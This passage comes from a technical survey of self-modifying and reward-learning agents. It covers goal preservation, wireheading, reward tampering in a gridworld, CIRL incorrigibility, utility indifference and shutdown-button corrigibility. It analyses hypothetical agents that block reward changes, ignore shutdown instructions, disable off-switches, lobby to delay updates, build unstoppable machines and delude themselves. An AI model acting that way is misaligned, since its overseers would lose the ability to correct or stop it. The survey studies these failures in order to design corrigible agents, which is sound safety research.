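A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* answers with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic says she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and is passing up something she needs to get one. Another critic puts the dispute in terms of two sums. Realistic agents maximize the sum in which every later state is scored by their present utility function, while the hedonistic agents of the previous section maximize the sum in which each state is scored by the function they will have then.

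Southan and colleagues replied that the argument assumes neither sum. Once an agent has dropped a goal, failing at it no longer counts for or against anything. To apply this to the worker, we leave out every step after it gives up $r_0$. Keeping $r_0$ is then worth 6 and giving it up after one step of work is worth 0.6, so the worker still keeps it. If we subtract 0.6 from both rewards, the reward is 0 for work and −0.6 for idling. Keeping $r_0$ and giving it up are then both worth 0, so the worker is indifferent, as they would expect.

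Subtracting a constant from every reward makes a difference here, unlike in the standard problem, because the worker's choice determines how many steps count. The indifference therefore depends on treating a goal purely as a source of possible failures. If achieving the goal has value, the worker loses something by giving it up, even when later failures don't count.

Southan and colleagues are right that means-rationality alone doesn't determine which sum an agent maximizes. Theorem 16 assumes that the agent uses its present function throughout, and whether a particular agent does so depends on how it works. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to reach a conclusion closer to Omohundro's. He finds that even if an agent's intrinsic desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality biases it toward preserving them.

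### When a change matters in itself

Like the theorem about hedonistic agents, Theorem 16 assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend on the modifications themselves. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a similar property, calling a goal *basic* if it places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. An agent with a basic goal protects that goal only because the goal affects how its successor behaves.

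This assumption fails in Omohundro's exceptions. A utility function that measures how long the stored utility function is zero depends directly on the modification. When an opponent reads the agent's utility function to decide whether to attack, the agent's observations depend on that function.

The realistic worker can also face such a situation. Suppose its employer inspects the stored function after the first step and shuts down any worker that still has $r_0$, but allows a function that rewards changing activity. With that function, the worker would work every second step. Keeping $r_0$ is then worth 0.6, and installing the allowed function is worth $0.6/(1-0.81)$, or about 3.2. Both values count only the reward that $r_0$ gives for work. The worker therefore replaces $r_0$, because doing so has the higher value under $r_0$.

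The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step, since a real agent would have to learn the effects of changing itself. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the formal results on self-modification as conditional on their assumptions, and warns that constraints verified for one version of a system may fail after a revision.

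Even where all the assumptions hold, preserving the initial utility function is good only if that function was right. A realistic agent will resist people who try to correct a badly written function. It may also remove parts of itself that its designers wanted. Agents often need to explore, trying actions that look worse than the best-known option in order to learn about the world. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may turn exploration off because it usually lowers expected utility.

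### Changing the inputs instead

Theorem 16 does not rule out wireheading, where an agent keeps its utility function but tampers with the function's inputs. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility is the number in the register, the robot can increase the number without playing.

Ring and Orseau model this with a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses. Each of the agent's actions includes a small program for the box, and this program can replace any incoming observation with another. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which agents would use the box, and offer what they call arguments rather than full proofs.

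An agent whose utility is the latest reward it receives will program the box to output a reward of 1 forever. It may not be certain that the box exists, so let $p$ be the probability it assigns to this, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if a world without a box would pay the maximum. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

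$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For an agent that expects 0.6 per step, the threshold is about 0.71. The threshold is below 1 whenever $\bar r$ is below 1, so an agent that can become confident enough about the box will end up using it.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent also use the box. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations feeds itself the shortest sequence that counts as success. An agent that tries to predict its observations feeds itself something predictable. Both stop receiving information about the world, whereas the reward-seeker can change the reward and let all other information through. Only the knowledge seeker from the previous section has no lasting use for the box.

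Hibbard's reply is to define utility on the state of the world as the agent understands it. The agent first infers a model $q$ of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the model's internal states $z$, weighted by their probability:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z\,|\,h,q)\; u_q(h,z).$$

The second of his two examples has a variable $s$ that is either true or false. The environment redraws $s$ at random every four steps. The agent normally observes $s$, but it can switch on an override and choose what it observes. The agent's utility is 1 when its previous action matched the current value of $s$, and 0 otherwise.

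An agent that watches $s$ can predict it on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average utility is $(1+1+1+0.5)/4 = 0.875$. With the override permanently on, it would have to guess at every step and would average 0.5, so it leaves the override off. If the utility depended on the observation instead of on $s$, the agent could set each observation to match its previous action and get a utility of 1 at every step.

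The agent has to learn that $s$ and its observation are different things. It can learn this by switching the override on for a step or two and then off again. The observation usually returns to its earlier value, so something other than the observation must have stored that value. The shortest model that fits the agent's experience then contains a separate variable for $s$, and the utility function applies to this variable.

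In this example the agent avoids the box because it needs accurate observations to predict $s$. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so its utility would give it no reason to avoid the box. It would have no reason to use the box either. Hibbard argues from examples and does not prove that agents of this kind never delude themselves.

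The designer must also describe what the agent should care about before the agent has a model, and the description may later match nothing in the model, or the wrong thing. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a shorter presentation of the proposal, points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than self-delusion, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

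Hibbard's design also includes a planned change of utility function. Until some step $M$, a training function rewards the agent for learning about its environment, and after that the model-based function replaces it. If the agent judged the whole future by the training function, it would have a reason to prevent the switch, by Proposition 4. The designer can avoid this by combining both into one function of the history, which scores the steps before $M$ by the training function and the later steps by the model-based function. The agent then has the same function throughout, and that function already includes the switch at step $M$.

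## Rocks and diamonds: a reward function that others can also change

An agent that picks its own successor can protect its utility function by picking a successor with the same one. It has less control if a programmer can also change the function to correct a mistake, or if a fault can corrupt the memory that holds it. The agent can still judge the future by its present function, but its successor may follow a different one.

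In the two-step game from the first section, for example, an outside program swaps the agent's payoffs of 10 for sending A twice (AA) and −1 for sending A and then B (AB).

Under the original payoffs, an agent that overlooks the change ends up with −1, and one that foresees it gets 1. The second agent would also give up as much as 9 to stop the program from running, while the first would give up nothing. If the program runs only with probability $p$, opening with A is worth $10 - 11p$ on average. This is more than 1 when $p$ is below about 0.82, so an agent that knows $p$ should open with A in that case.

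The commenter who devised the game also proposed adding a fourth agent to Heinisch's three. It scores the future by its current utility function but knows that it will choose each later action by the function it has at that time. The commenter described it as a set of agents, one for each possible utility function, playing a game with each other. This agent refuses the Simpleton Gambit.

### The gridworld

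Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study the same problem in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its designers want it to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. At step $t$ it receives

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

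Each of the two parameters has its own square on the board, and stepping on that square flips the parameter between −1 and +1. A user occupies another square, and visiting the user sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. These values are reversed at the start, so the agent earns reward for rocks. The user stands in the agent's way, but the agent can walk around.

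Everitt and colleagues compare three agents. If there is one rock and one diamond to gather, the agents end up with these rewards per step:

| Agent | What it does | Reward received | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 and gathers both objects | 2 | 0 |
| Considering | Avoids the user and the parameter squares, and gathers the rock | 1 | −1 |
| Ignoring | Passes the user and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

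The standard agent maximizes the reward it will actually receive, so it scores each step by the reward function in force at that step. The other two use *current-reward-function optimization*, scoring the whole future by the reward function they have now. The considering agent, like the realistic agent of the previous section, foresees that it will choose later actions using whatever reward function it has then. The ignoring agent, like the ignorant agent, plans as if it would choose all its later actions using its current reward function.

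Both agents are time-inconsistent, and they are named for whether they take this into account. After the reward function changes, each agent plans with the new one and may undo its own work. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then push them out again to make room for diamonds.

The ignoring agent does what the designers want here partly because of the layout. It sets out to gather rocks, and its direct route happens to pass through the user's square. It has no reason to seek a correction, so it would keep gathering rocks if the user stood in a far corner. It would also walk across a parameter square if one lay on its route.

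### One function scores and another acts

The considering agent needs two equations. Let $\theta$ be the function that does the scoring and $\eta$ the function in force at some later step. Write $\pi(s,\eta)$ for the action the agent takes in state $s$ when $\eta$ is in force, and $W_\theta(s,\eta)$ for the return from that point on, scored by $\theta$. Then

$$\pi(s,\theta) \in \arg\max_a \Big[ R(s,a;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s',\eta'} P(s',\eta'|s,\theta,a)\, W_\theta(s',\eta') \Big],$$

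$$W_\theta(s,\eta) = R(s,\pi(s,\eta);\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s',\eta'} P(s',\eta'|s,\eta,\pi(s,\eta))\, W_\theta(s',\eta').$$

The transition probabilities now include changes to the reward function, whoever makes them. Each possible reward function has its own $W$, and all the $W$s depend on the same $\pi$, because $\theta$ is used to score actions chosen under $\eta$.

If there is a last step, the agent can solve the equations backward from it. Everitt and colleagues give pseudocode that finds the best last action under each possible function, then treats those actions as fixed while finding the best action one step earlier, and so on. For an endless future, *Corrigibility Transformation* defines the best policies for all possible goals together, as an equilibrium.

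These equations have the same structure and difficulties as those of the present-biased agent that foresees its own bias. For a fixed $\pi$ there is exactly one bounded $W$, but more than one pair $(\pi, W)$ may satisfy both equations. Ties also matter, because if the new payoffs for AA and AB in the two-step game were equal, the agent would be indifferent at the second step, even though its choice would be worth either 10 or −1 by the original payoffs.

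In the previous section, the realistic agent could recover the ordinary Bellman equation by choosing a successor that shared its reward function. Here someone else may change the function, so $W_\theta(s,\theta)$ is usually lower than the ordinary optimal value. The ignoring agent still solves the ordinary equation, with its current function in place of $R$, and solves it again after every change. Its solution is the best return it could earn if the function never changed, which may be more than it will get.

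### A worker whose reward may change

Suppose that after each step there is a probability of 0.1 that the worker's employer permanently replaces $r_0$ with $r_1$. While it has $r_0$ the worker works, and once it has $r_1$ it idles, which is worth nothing by $r_0$. The considering worker therefore values its future at

$$W = 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.9\,W, \qquad W = \frac{0.6}{0.19} \approx 3.16.$$

The ignoring worker believes its future is worth 6. Both do the same work, so both actually earn 3.16 on average, as measured by $r_0$.

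The considering worker and the ignoring worker behave differently if they can give up some reward to block the change. Giving up $c$ per step to block it yields a return of $(0.6-c)/0.1$. The considering worker will do this if $c$ is below about 0.28, because the return then exceeds the 3.16 it would get without blocking. The ignoring worker won't give up any reward, because it expects to keep working anyway.

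The ignoring worker also gives up too much reward for the sake of work it will never do. Suppose neither worker can block the change, but each can give up 2 units of reward now for a tool that raises the reward for work from 0.6 to 0.9, starting at the next step. The ignoring worker values the tool at $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ and takes it. The considering worker allows for the chance of losing $r_0$, values the tool at about 1.28, and declines it.

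A standard worker scores each step by the reward function it has at that step, so it favors the change. It values its future at $(0.6 + 0.9)/0.19 \approx 7.89$, and would give up as much as 1.7 in reward to have $r_1$ from the next step on.

Whether the considering or the ignoring design is better depends on why the function changes. If blocking costs almost nothing, the two workers' behavior has these values:

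| Worker | Judged by $r_0$ | Judged by $r_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Considering, blocks the change | 6 | 0 |
| Ignoring, lets it happen | 3.16 | 4.74 |

If the change would be an accident, the employer is better off with the worker that blocks it. But if $r_0$ was a mistake and $r_1$ corrects it, that worker never does what the employer wants. Everitt and colleagues likewise conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidental changes or to let the user change it.

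### Three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects to find out when an agent has a reason to influence its reward function. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that thing to a reward. When such a chain exists, whether the agent can gain depends on the numbers.

In the considering agent's planning, its present action affects its next reward function, which affects its next action and, through that action, later states and rewards. This gives it a reason to preserve the function. The ignoring agent's planning leaves out the effect of the next reward function on the next action, so it lacks this reason. Three assumptions rule out other ways for the reward function to affect later states and rewards.

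The reward function is *private* if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It is not private if others can read it and respond to it. Suppose a trading partner inspects the function and cooperates only with agents whose function rewards cooperation. The agent may then install such a function to get the partner to cooperate, even if the agent doesn't value cooperation for its own sake.

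The function is *uninformative* if knowing it does not help the agent predict how the world will respond to its actions. Suppose the user knows which of two corridors is flooded and makes the function penalize that one. A considering agent might damage its own function just to see which penalty the user puts back. An ignoring agent would not do this if it also assumes it will never observe its later functions.

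The function is *state-based* if the score for a step depends on the state of the world and not on which function the agent has at that step. Suppose instead that $r_0$ gave a bonus of 0.3 for every step in which the worker still had $r_0$. Even the ignoring worker would then sacrifice up to about 0.14 per step to guard $r_0$. A bonus for losing $r_0$ would give it a reason to cause the change.

If all three assumptions hold, the considering agent's only reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it, or at least the behavior it leads to. The ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function as long as the private and state-based assumptions hold. Everitt and colleagues expect many real situations to violate at least one of the three.

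### Learning the intended reward

The considering agent resists correction and the ignoring agent doesn't expect it, so neither plans for it in a useful way. Under *direct learning*, the agent treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and treats whatever the user says or does as evidence about it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a game between a human who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't, where the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward.

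The ordinary Bellman equation applies again if the state includes the agent's belief $b$, which gives a probability to each candidate function:

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,R(s,a;\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s',b')\big] \Big].$$

The agent updates its belief $b$ on the new evidence with Bayes' rule to get its next belief $b'$. Learning changes the belief but not how the agent scores a given state and belief, so the agent does not disagree with its later self.

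Suppose the worker thinks its employer is equally likely to want $r_0$ or $r_1$. With no further evidence it idles, which is worth 0.5 per step and 5 in total. If it will get an honest answer before the next step, it idles once and can then expect 6 or 10 with equal probability, for a total of $0.5 + 0.9 \times 8 = 7.7$. It would therefore give up as much as 2.7 in value to get the answer. Bribing the employer to say "$r_1$" would gain it nothing, because it could learn nothing from the reply. The worker still needs a common scale for the two functions. If $r_0$ gave 6 for work instead of 0.6, the worker would work while it was unsure.

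In the gridworld, a direct learner that knows it can trust the user goes to the user first and then gathers diamonds. If the three assumptions hold for the user's messages, it tries to influence those messages only to make them more informative. Even this can be harmful, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates the user. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) proves that if a human decides only by immediate outcomes, an assistant may need to interfere with what the human can see in order to learn what the human wants. The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if the human can tell it directly. When human and assistant each see only part of the situation, the assistant may also have a reason to disable its off-switch, even if the human is perfectly rational (*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*,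 2024).

A direct learner never observes the intended reward, so it also depends on its designers' assumptions about how the user's behavior relates to that reward, and it cannot check them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if the designers make a mistake. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows the risky action's value and advises the robot. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, so the robot assigns the risky action a value of 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human says, and ignores an instruction to shut down. The resulting losses make the average return over all cases negative. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown instruction can raise the average to 0.9, but the problem returns if the robot can avoid the situations in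 which the instruction works.

Direct learning can also require a lot of computation. In the original method, the planner has to consider every rule that assigns a human action to each possible reward function. With five human actions and ten reward functions, there are almost ten million such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by changing the Bellman update. The human knows the reward function, so the planner can work out her best response to each of the robot's plans and ignore the rest. The update also works for an imperfect human, as long as the planner can predict her actions from the values she assigns to them.

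Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help a player build a house in Minecraft without knowing which of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses the player wanted. In tests with a simulated player, the assistant reduced the number of blocks the player had to place or break from about 200 to 158. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study repeated games in which the human's preferences may change from round to round. They give efficient methods that in the long run obtain at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would, and prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture about computation is false.

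### Learning that the agent can steer

An agent that learns its reward function may be able to choose what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a child who asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows the first answer it gets. A banker's reward is 10 and a doctor's is 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother, even if asking her lowers its reward by 1 under both reward functions, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is still more than 1.

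A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions make no difference, on average, to which reward function it learns. This condition is too weak to stop an agent from reversing its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and before the toss the agent can arrange to be rewarded for losing. Whether or not it does this, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent chooses to be rewarded for losing. It could not do this if the process were *uninfluenceable*, which means that the learned function depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot affect, as in direct learning.

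A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a *counterfactual* reward function. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is told to maximize whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour, so it can write its own. It would gain nothing by doing this if it were told to maximize the function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on. More generally, the designer picks a harmless default policy, and the agent scores what actually happens by the function it would have learned under that policy.

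Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small board with money on one side of the agent and a stethoscope on the other. The father was one square away and the mother was two. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The ordinary learner weighted the two careers equally until it asked a parent.

| What the parents say | What the ordinary learner does | Its correct reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
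|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each says either at random | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first two cases, both learners already knew what the parents would say. The counterfactual learner acted on that knowledge directly. The ordinary learner made a pointless trip in the first case, and in the second it avoided a question whose answer would have lowered its reward.

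The counterfactual approach has drawbacks. The agent must predict what would have happened under a policy it isn't following, which may take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designers have to settle most of its details in advance.

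Both approaches are harder to apply if what the user wants changes over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that scores outcomes by Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Scoring by the preferences he would have had without the assistant leads to the same result, because without its encouragement he would never have become a poet and would still want to be one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and at which time. Each either allows unwanted influence on the user in some cases or is so cautious that the assistant may do nothing useful.

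Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with the ignoring design. The agent plans for what it may learn about its reward function but ignores the possibility that someone will change the learning process itself, so it has no reason to prevent such a change. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current function, which turns the agent into an ordinary ignoring agent.

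## An agent compensated for changes to its reward

An agent that foresees a change to its reward function usually has a reason to prevent it or bring it about, depending on which function scores its future. The ignoring agent of the previous section lacks such a reason only because it mispredicts its own behavior. Another approach adjusts the agent's reward instead of its predictions, so that the agent neither gains nor loses when its function changes. Some adjustments don't affect the best policy, and they show what form effective compensation must take.

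### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no choice. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes. Take any bounded function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, called a *potential*, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Designers use such terms for *reward shaping*, which gives a learning program extra reward for progress toward a distant goal.

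The proof is a cancellation. Along any path, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials between $\Phi(s_0)$ and $\Phi(s_n)$ cancel, and the last term, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$, shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so all policies gain the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

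The worker has only one ordinary state. Setting $\Phi = -10$ in that state adds $-9 + 10 = 1$ to both of $r_0$'s rewards, raising them to 1.6 for work and 1 for idling. The value of working forever rises from 6 to 16, and the worker still works.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless we assume more about the environment. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for each step toward a goal, but no penalty for stepping back, may pace back and forth forever. A potential-based reward would prevent this by penalizing each step back.

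Shaping therefore can't stop a worker from switching to $r_1$ if it scores each step by the function it then has. Suppose the potential is 0 while the worker has $r_0$ and −4 while it has $r_1$. Shaping subtracts 3.6 from the worker's reward when it switches, then adds 0.4 at every later step under $r_1$. Discounted to the time of the switch, those additions total $0.9 \times 0.4/0.1 = 3.6$, which cancels the penalty. To remove the reason to switch, we have to keep the penalty but drop the later additions.

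### Paying for the switch

*Utility indifference* does this. When its function changes, the agent receives a one-time payment equal to the value it would have had under the old function minus its value under the new one. For the worker this is $6 - 10 = -4$, paid in the first step under $r_1$. Working once and switching is now worth

$$0.6 + 0.9 \times (10 - 4) = 6,$$

the same as keeping $r_0$ forever.

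*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with an AI that people have wired to explosives in case it turns against them. A capable AI would seize the detonator first. But if it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plan. Armstrong considers an event with two outcomes, such as a quantum measurement that triggers the explosives. Among worlds with the same history up to that event, he shifts the utilities of those with one outcome until their average matches that of the others. The AI's earlier decisions then don't depend on the probability of an explosion, and nobody needs to understand its utility function to make the adjustment.

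That correction balances two outcomes under a single utility function. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applied indifference to agents whose values change. The correction then has to balance the old utility function against the new one.

To write the Bellman equation with this payment, let $V_\theta(s)$ be the ordinary optimal value for an agent that has function $\theta$ forever. Then

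$$V(s,\theta) = \max_{a,\,\theta'} \Big[ R(s,a;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big( V(s',\theta') + V_\theta(s') - V_{\theta'}(s') \big) \Big].$$

Try $V(s,\theta) = V_\theta(s)$ as a solution. The terms $V(s',\theta')$ and $V_{\theta'}(s')$ cancel, leaving

$$V_\theta(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_\theta(s') \Big],$$

which is the ordinary optimality equation for $\theta$. The contraction argument still applies, so there is no other bounded solution. The new function $\theta'$ has dropped out, and the agent plans as if its function would never change. The same cancellation works when someone else chooses $\theta'$, as long as the stored function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

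An ignoring worker whose employer may replace $r_0$ also values its future at 6, but it is wrong, whereas the compensated worker's rewards and payments do average 6. The compensated worker scores everything by one fixed rule, so it never disagrees with its later self. But the two plans have different values under $r_0$ alone. Working once and then switching is worth only 0.6 by that measure, yet the compensated worker won't give up anything to avoid it.

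*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this kind of change a "seamless transition" and relates it to *effective disbelief*, where an agent acts as if some event could never happen. For example, if an agent's reward is the same constant whenever a coin lands heads, the agent will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't change its reward.

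### The shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether a fixed utility function could make an agent accept correction instead of guarding its present goal. They wanted an agent with no reason to search for ways to deceive, and doubted that penalties for deception would produce one, since the agent would still have a reason to search for deceptions that the penalties didn't cover.

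Their test case is a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function, $U_N$, for normal operation and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. Simply switching from $U_N$ to $U_S$ when they press the button fails in one of two ways. If shutting down is worth too little, the agent will try to prevent the press. If it is worth too much, the agent will try to cause the press, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm the programmers.

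Soares and colleagues therefore added a payment to $U_S$ that depends on the agent's first action $a_1$:

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

They prove that the agent then shuts down when someone presses the button, and that until then it acts exactly like a $U_N$ maximizer that believes nobody will press it. It won't give anything up just to change the probability of a press. They conclude that three problems remain and that the method does not solve even this small case.

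The agent has no reason to keep its shutdown behavior working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button would lower $U_N$ by 0.1. Machines that can't stop would be a disaster under $U_S$, with a value of −1,000. If the agent builds them anyway, $U_S$ falls by 1,000, but the compensation rises by 1,000 to offset this and by another 0.1 because $U_N$ is higher. The agent therefore builds the unstoppable machines, however large the disaster and however small the gain in $U_N$. Soares and colleagues thought this problem hard to fix, because a perfect $U_N$ maximizer would do the same.

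The agent can also gain by "managing the news". Suppose a coin toss gives it a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a mechanical arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected utility without a press is then 10, so the compensation raises the agent's utility after tails to 10 as well. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might remove this flaw.

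The compensation also has to match the agent's own estimates of value. Suppose the worker's programmers fix it at −4 in advance, and the worker later learns that its future under $r_1$ will be worth 12 instead of 10. Switching is now worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 8 = 7.8$, so the worker would give up as much as 1.8 to switch. If that future turns out to be worth only 8, switching is worth 4.2, and the worker would give up as much as 1.8 to prevent it. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent initially indifferent to shutdown may have a reason to resist it after winning a lottery. Recalculating the compensation at the time of the change avoids this, but the calculation must use the agent's own model of the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that it must do so even where the model is wrong.

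### When to calculate the payment

The Bellman version of the compensation already avoids the coin problem. It uses the old function's value in the state the agent has actually reached, and after tails that value is 0. Building the arm is then worth 5, the same as watching.

But compensation calculated this late can give the agent a reason to avoid the state where it receives it. Carey describes a robot whose reward for shutting down is set, once it reaches a state with a working shutdown button, to the reward it would otherwise expect. In that state, the robot is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. It may still avoid such states or modify itself so that it has no button.

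*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) reports the same gap in simulations of a car factory. A petrol car is initially worth 2 and an electric car 1, but after six steps the public updates the function so that a petrol car is worth −2. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay to the update. Without compensation it lobbies, and with enough influence it prevents the update altogether. When it receives the compensating payment, it never lobbies in this simulated world, however much influence it has.

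Holtman then let the public attack the factory and disable its petrol machinery if it kept making petrol cars after the update. The compensated agent would obey the update, so no attack would happen. But its compensation depends on the reward a hypothetical agent with the old function would get from that point on, and that agent would keep building petrol cars and provoke the attack. The update therefore lowers the compensation, and at moderate levels of influence the compensated agent lobbies to delay the update. At high levels it stops lobbying, because the hypothetical agent could delay the attack too.

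### Preparing for the new function

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that the objection about shutdown behavior comes partly from a model that places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. Holtman instead places the function inside the world and, as with the realistic agent of Everitt and co-authors, lets the agent foresee what its successors will do. He proves that this agent has a reason to protect the part of its program that obeys the new function.

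Suppose the worker could rewrite itself to keep working after its employer installs $r_1$. Its payment would still be −4, because the payment depends on how much reward a worker that maximizes $r_1$ could get. But it would get no reward under $r_1$, so its total after the switch to $r_1$ would be −4 instead of 6. It therefore doesn't rewrite itself.

This argument explains why the agent would preserve its program, but it does not extend to its equipment. If the worker lost the ability to idle, a worker that maximizes $r_1$ would lose it too, and the payment would rise to compensate. In one simulation, the factory's electric-car machinery will break at step 10 unless the agent gives up building one car at step 3. The compensated agent builds the car and produces nothing after the breakdown. In another simulation, just before the update, the agent stops production to build petrol machinery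 that it never uses, because the payment covers the profits the machinery would have brought.

To fix this, Holtman adds a large penalty, 10,000 in the simulations, whenever an agent with the new function could no longer earn some minimum amount. The agent then maintains the machinery and avoids building a second production line that it can't stop. But it no longer acts exactly like a maximizer of the old function, and someone has to choose the minimum in advance. The penalty also isn't triggered by an unstoppable machine that makes only petrol engines, because the new function counts only finished cars. For that case, Holtman relies on the expectation that advanced agents will prefer machines they can redirect.

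The proofs assume that the agent can keep its function intact. In a simulation where a stranger offers petrol cars in return for deleting the payment rule, the agent agrees for six cars. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the function, the agent requires about 5,006 cars, but the penalty also makes it easier to blackmail.

They also assume that nothing in the world reacts to which function the agent has stored. Without this assumption, Holtman found an incentive for "virtual self-sabotage". Suppose the worker builds a device that halves the earnings of any worker whose program contains only $r_1$. The compensated worker's program also contains the payment rule, so the device doesn't affect that worker. But the payment now subtracts 5 instead of 10, so the worker's total after the change rises from 6 to $10 + 6 - 5 = 11$. Holtman gives a revised payment that removes this incentive.

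### Priorities in place of payments

Nayebi's 2025 proposal uses five weighted utilities instead of balancing the old function against the new one. From highest priority to lowest, they are deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Because keeping the off-switch usable has its own utility, the agent has a direct reason to do it, which Soares and colleagues' agent lacked. New agents created by Nayebi's agent inherit the same five utilities, but only because Nayebi stipulates that they do.

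The agent scores +1 for deference if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval. This difference determines its choice in a single step, but over many steps, later rewards can outweigh the difference.

Nayebi's multi-step theorem requires the immediate gain from deferring to exceed the largest possible change in later rewards. If the weighted reward for each step lies between $-B$ and $B$, deferring gains at most $2B$ now, while the discounted total of later rewards can change by up to $2B\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is $18B$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. Nayebi acknowledges that larger weights cannot satisfy the requirement when $\gamma$ is 1/2 or more, and suggests limiting the rewards instead. But a common limit on every step's reward shrinks the immediate gain and the possible later change by the same factor.

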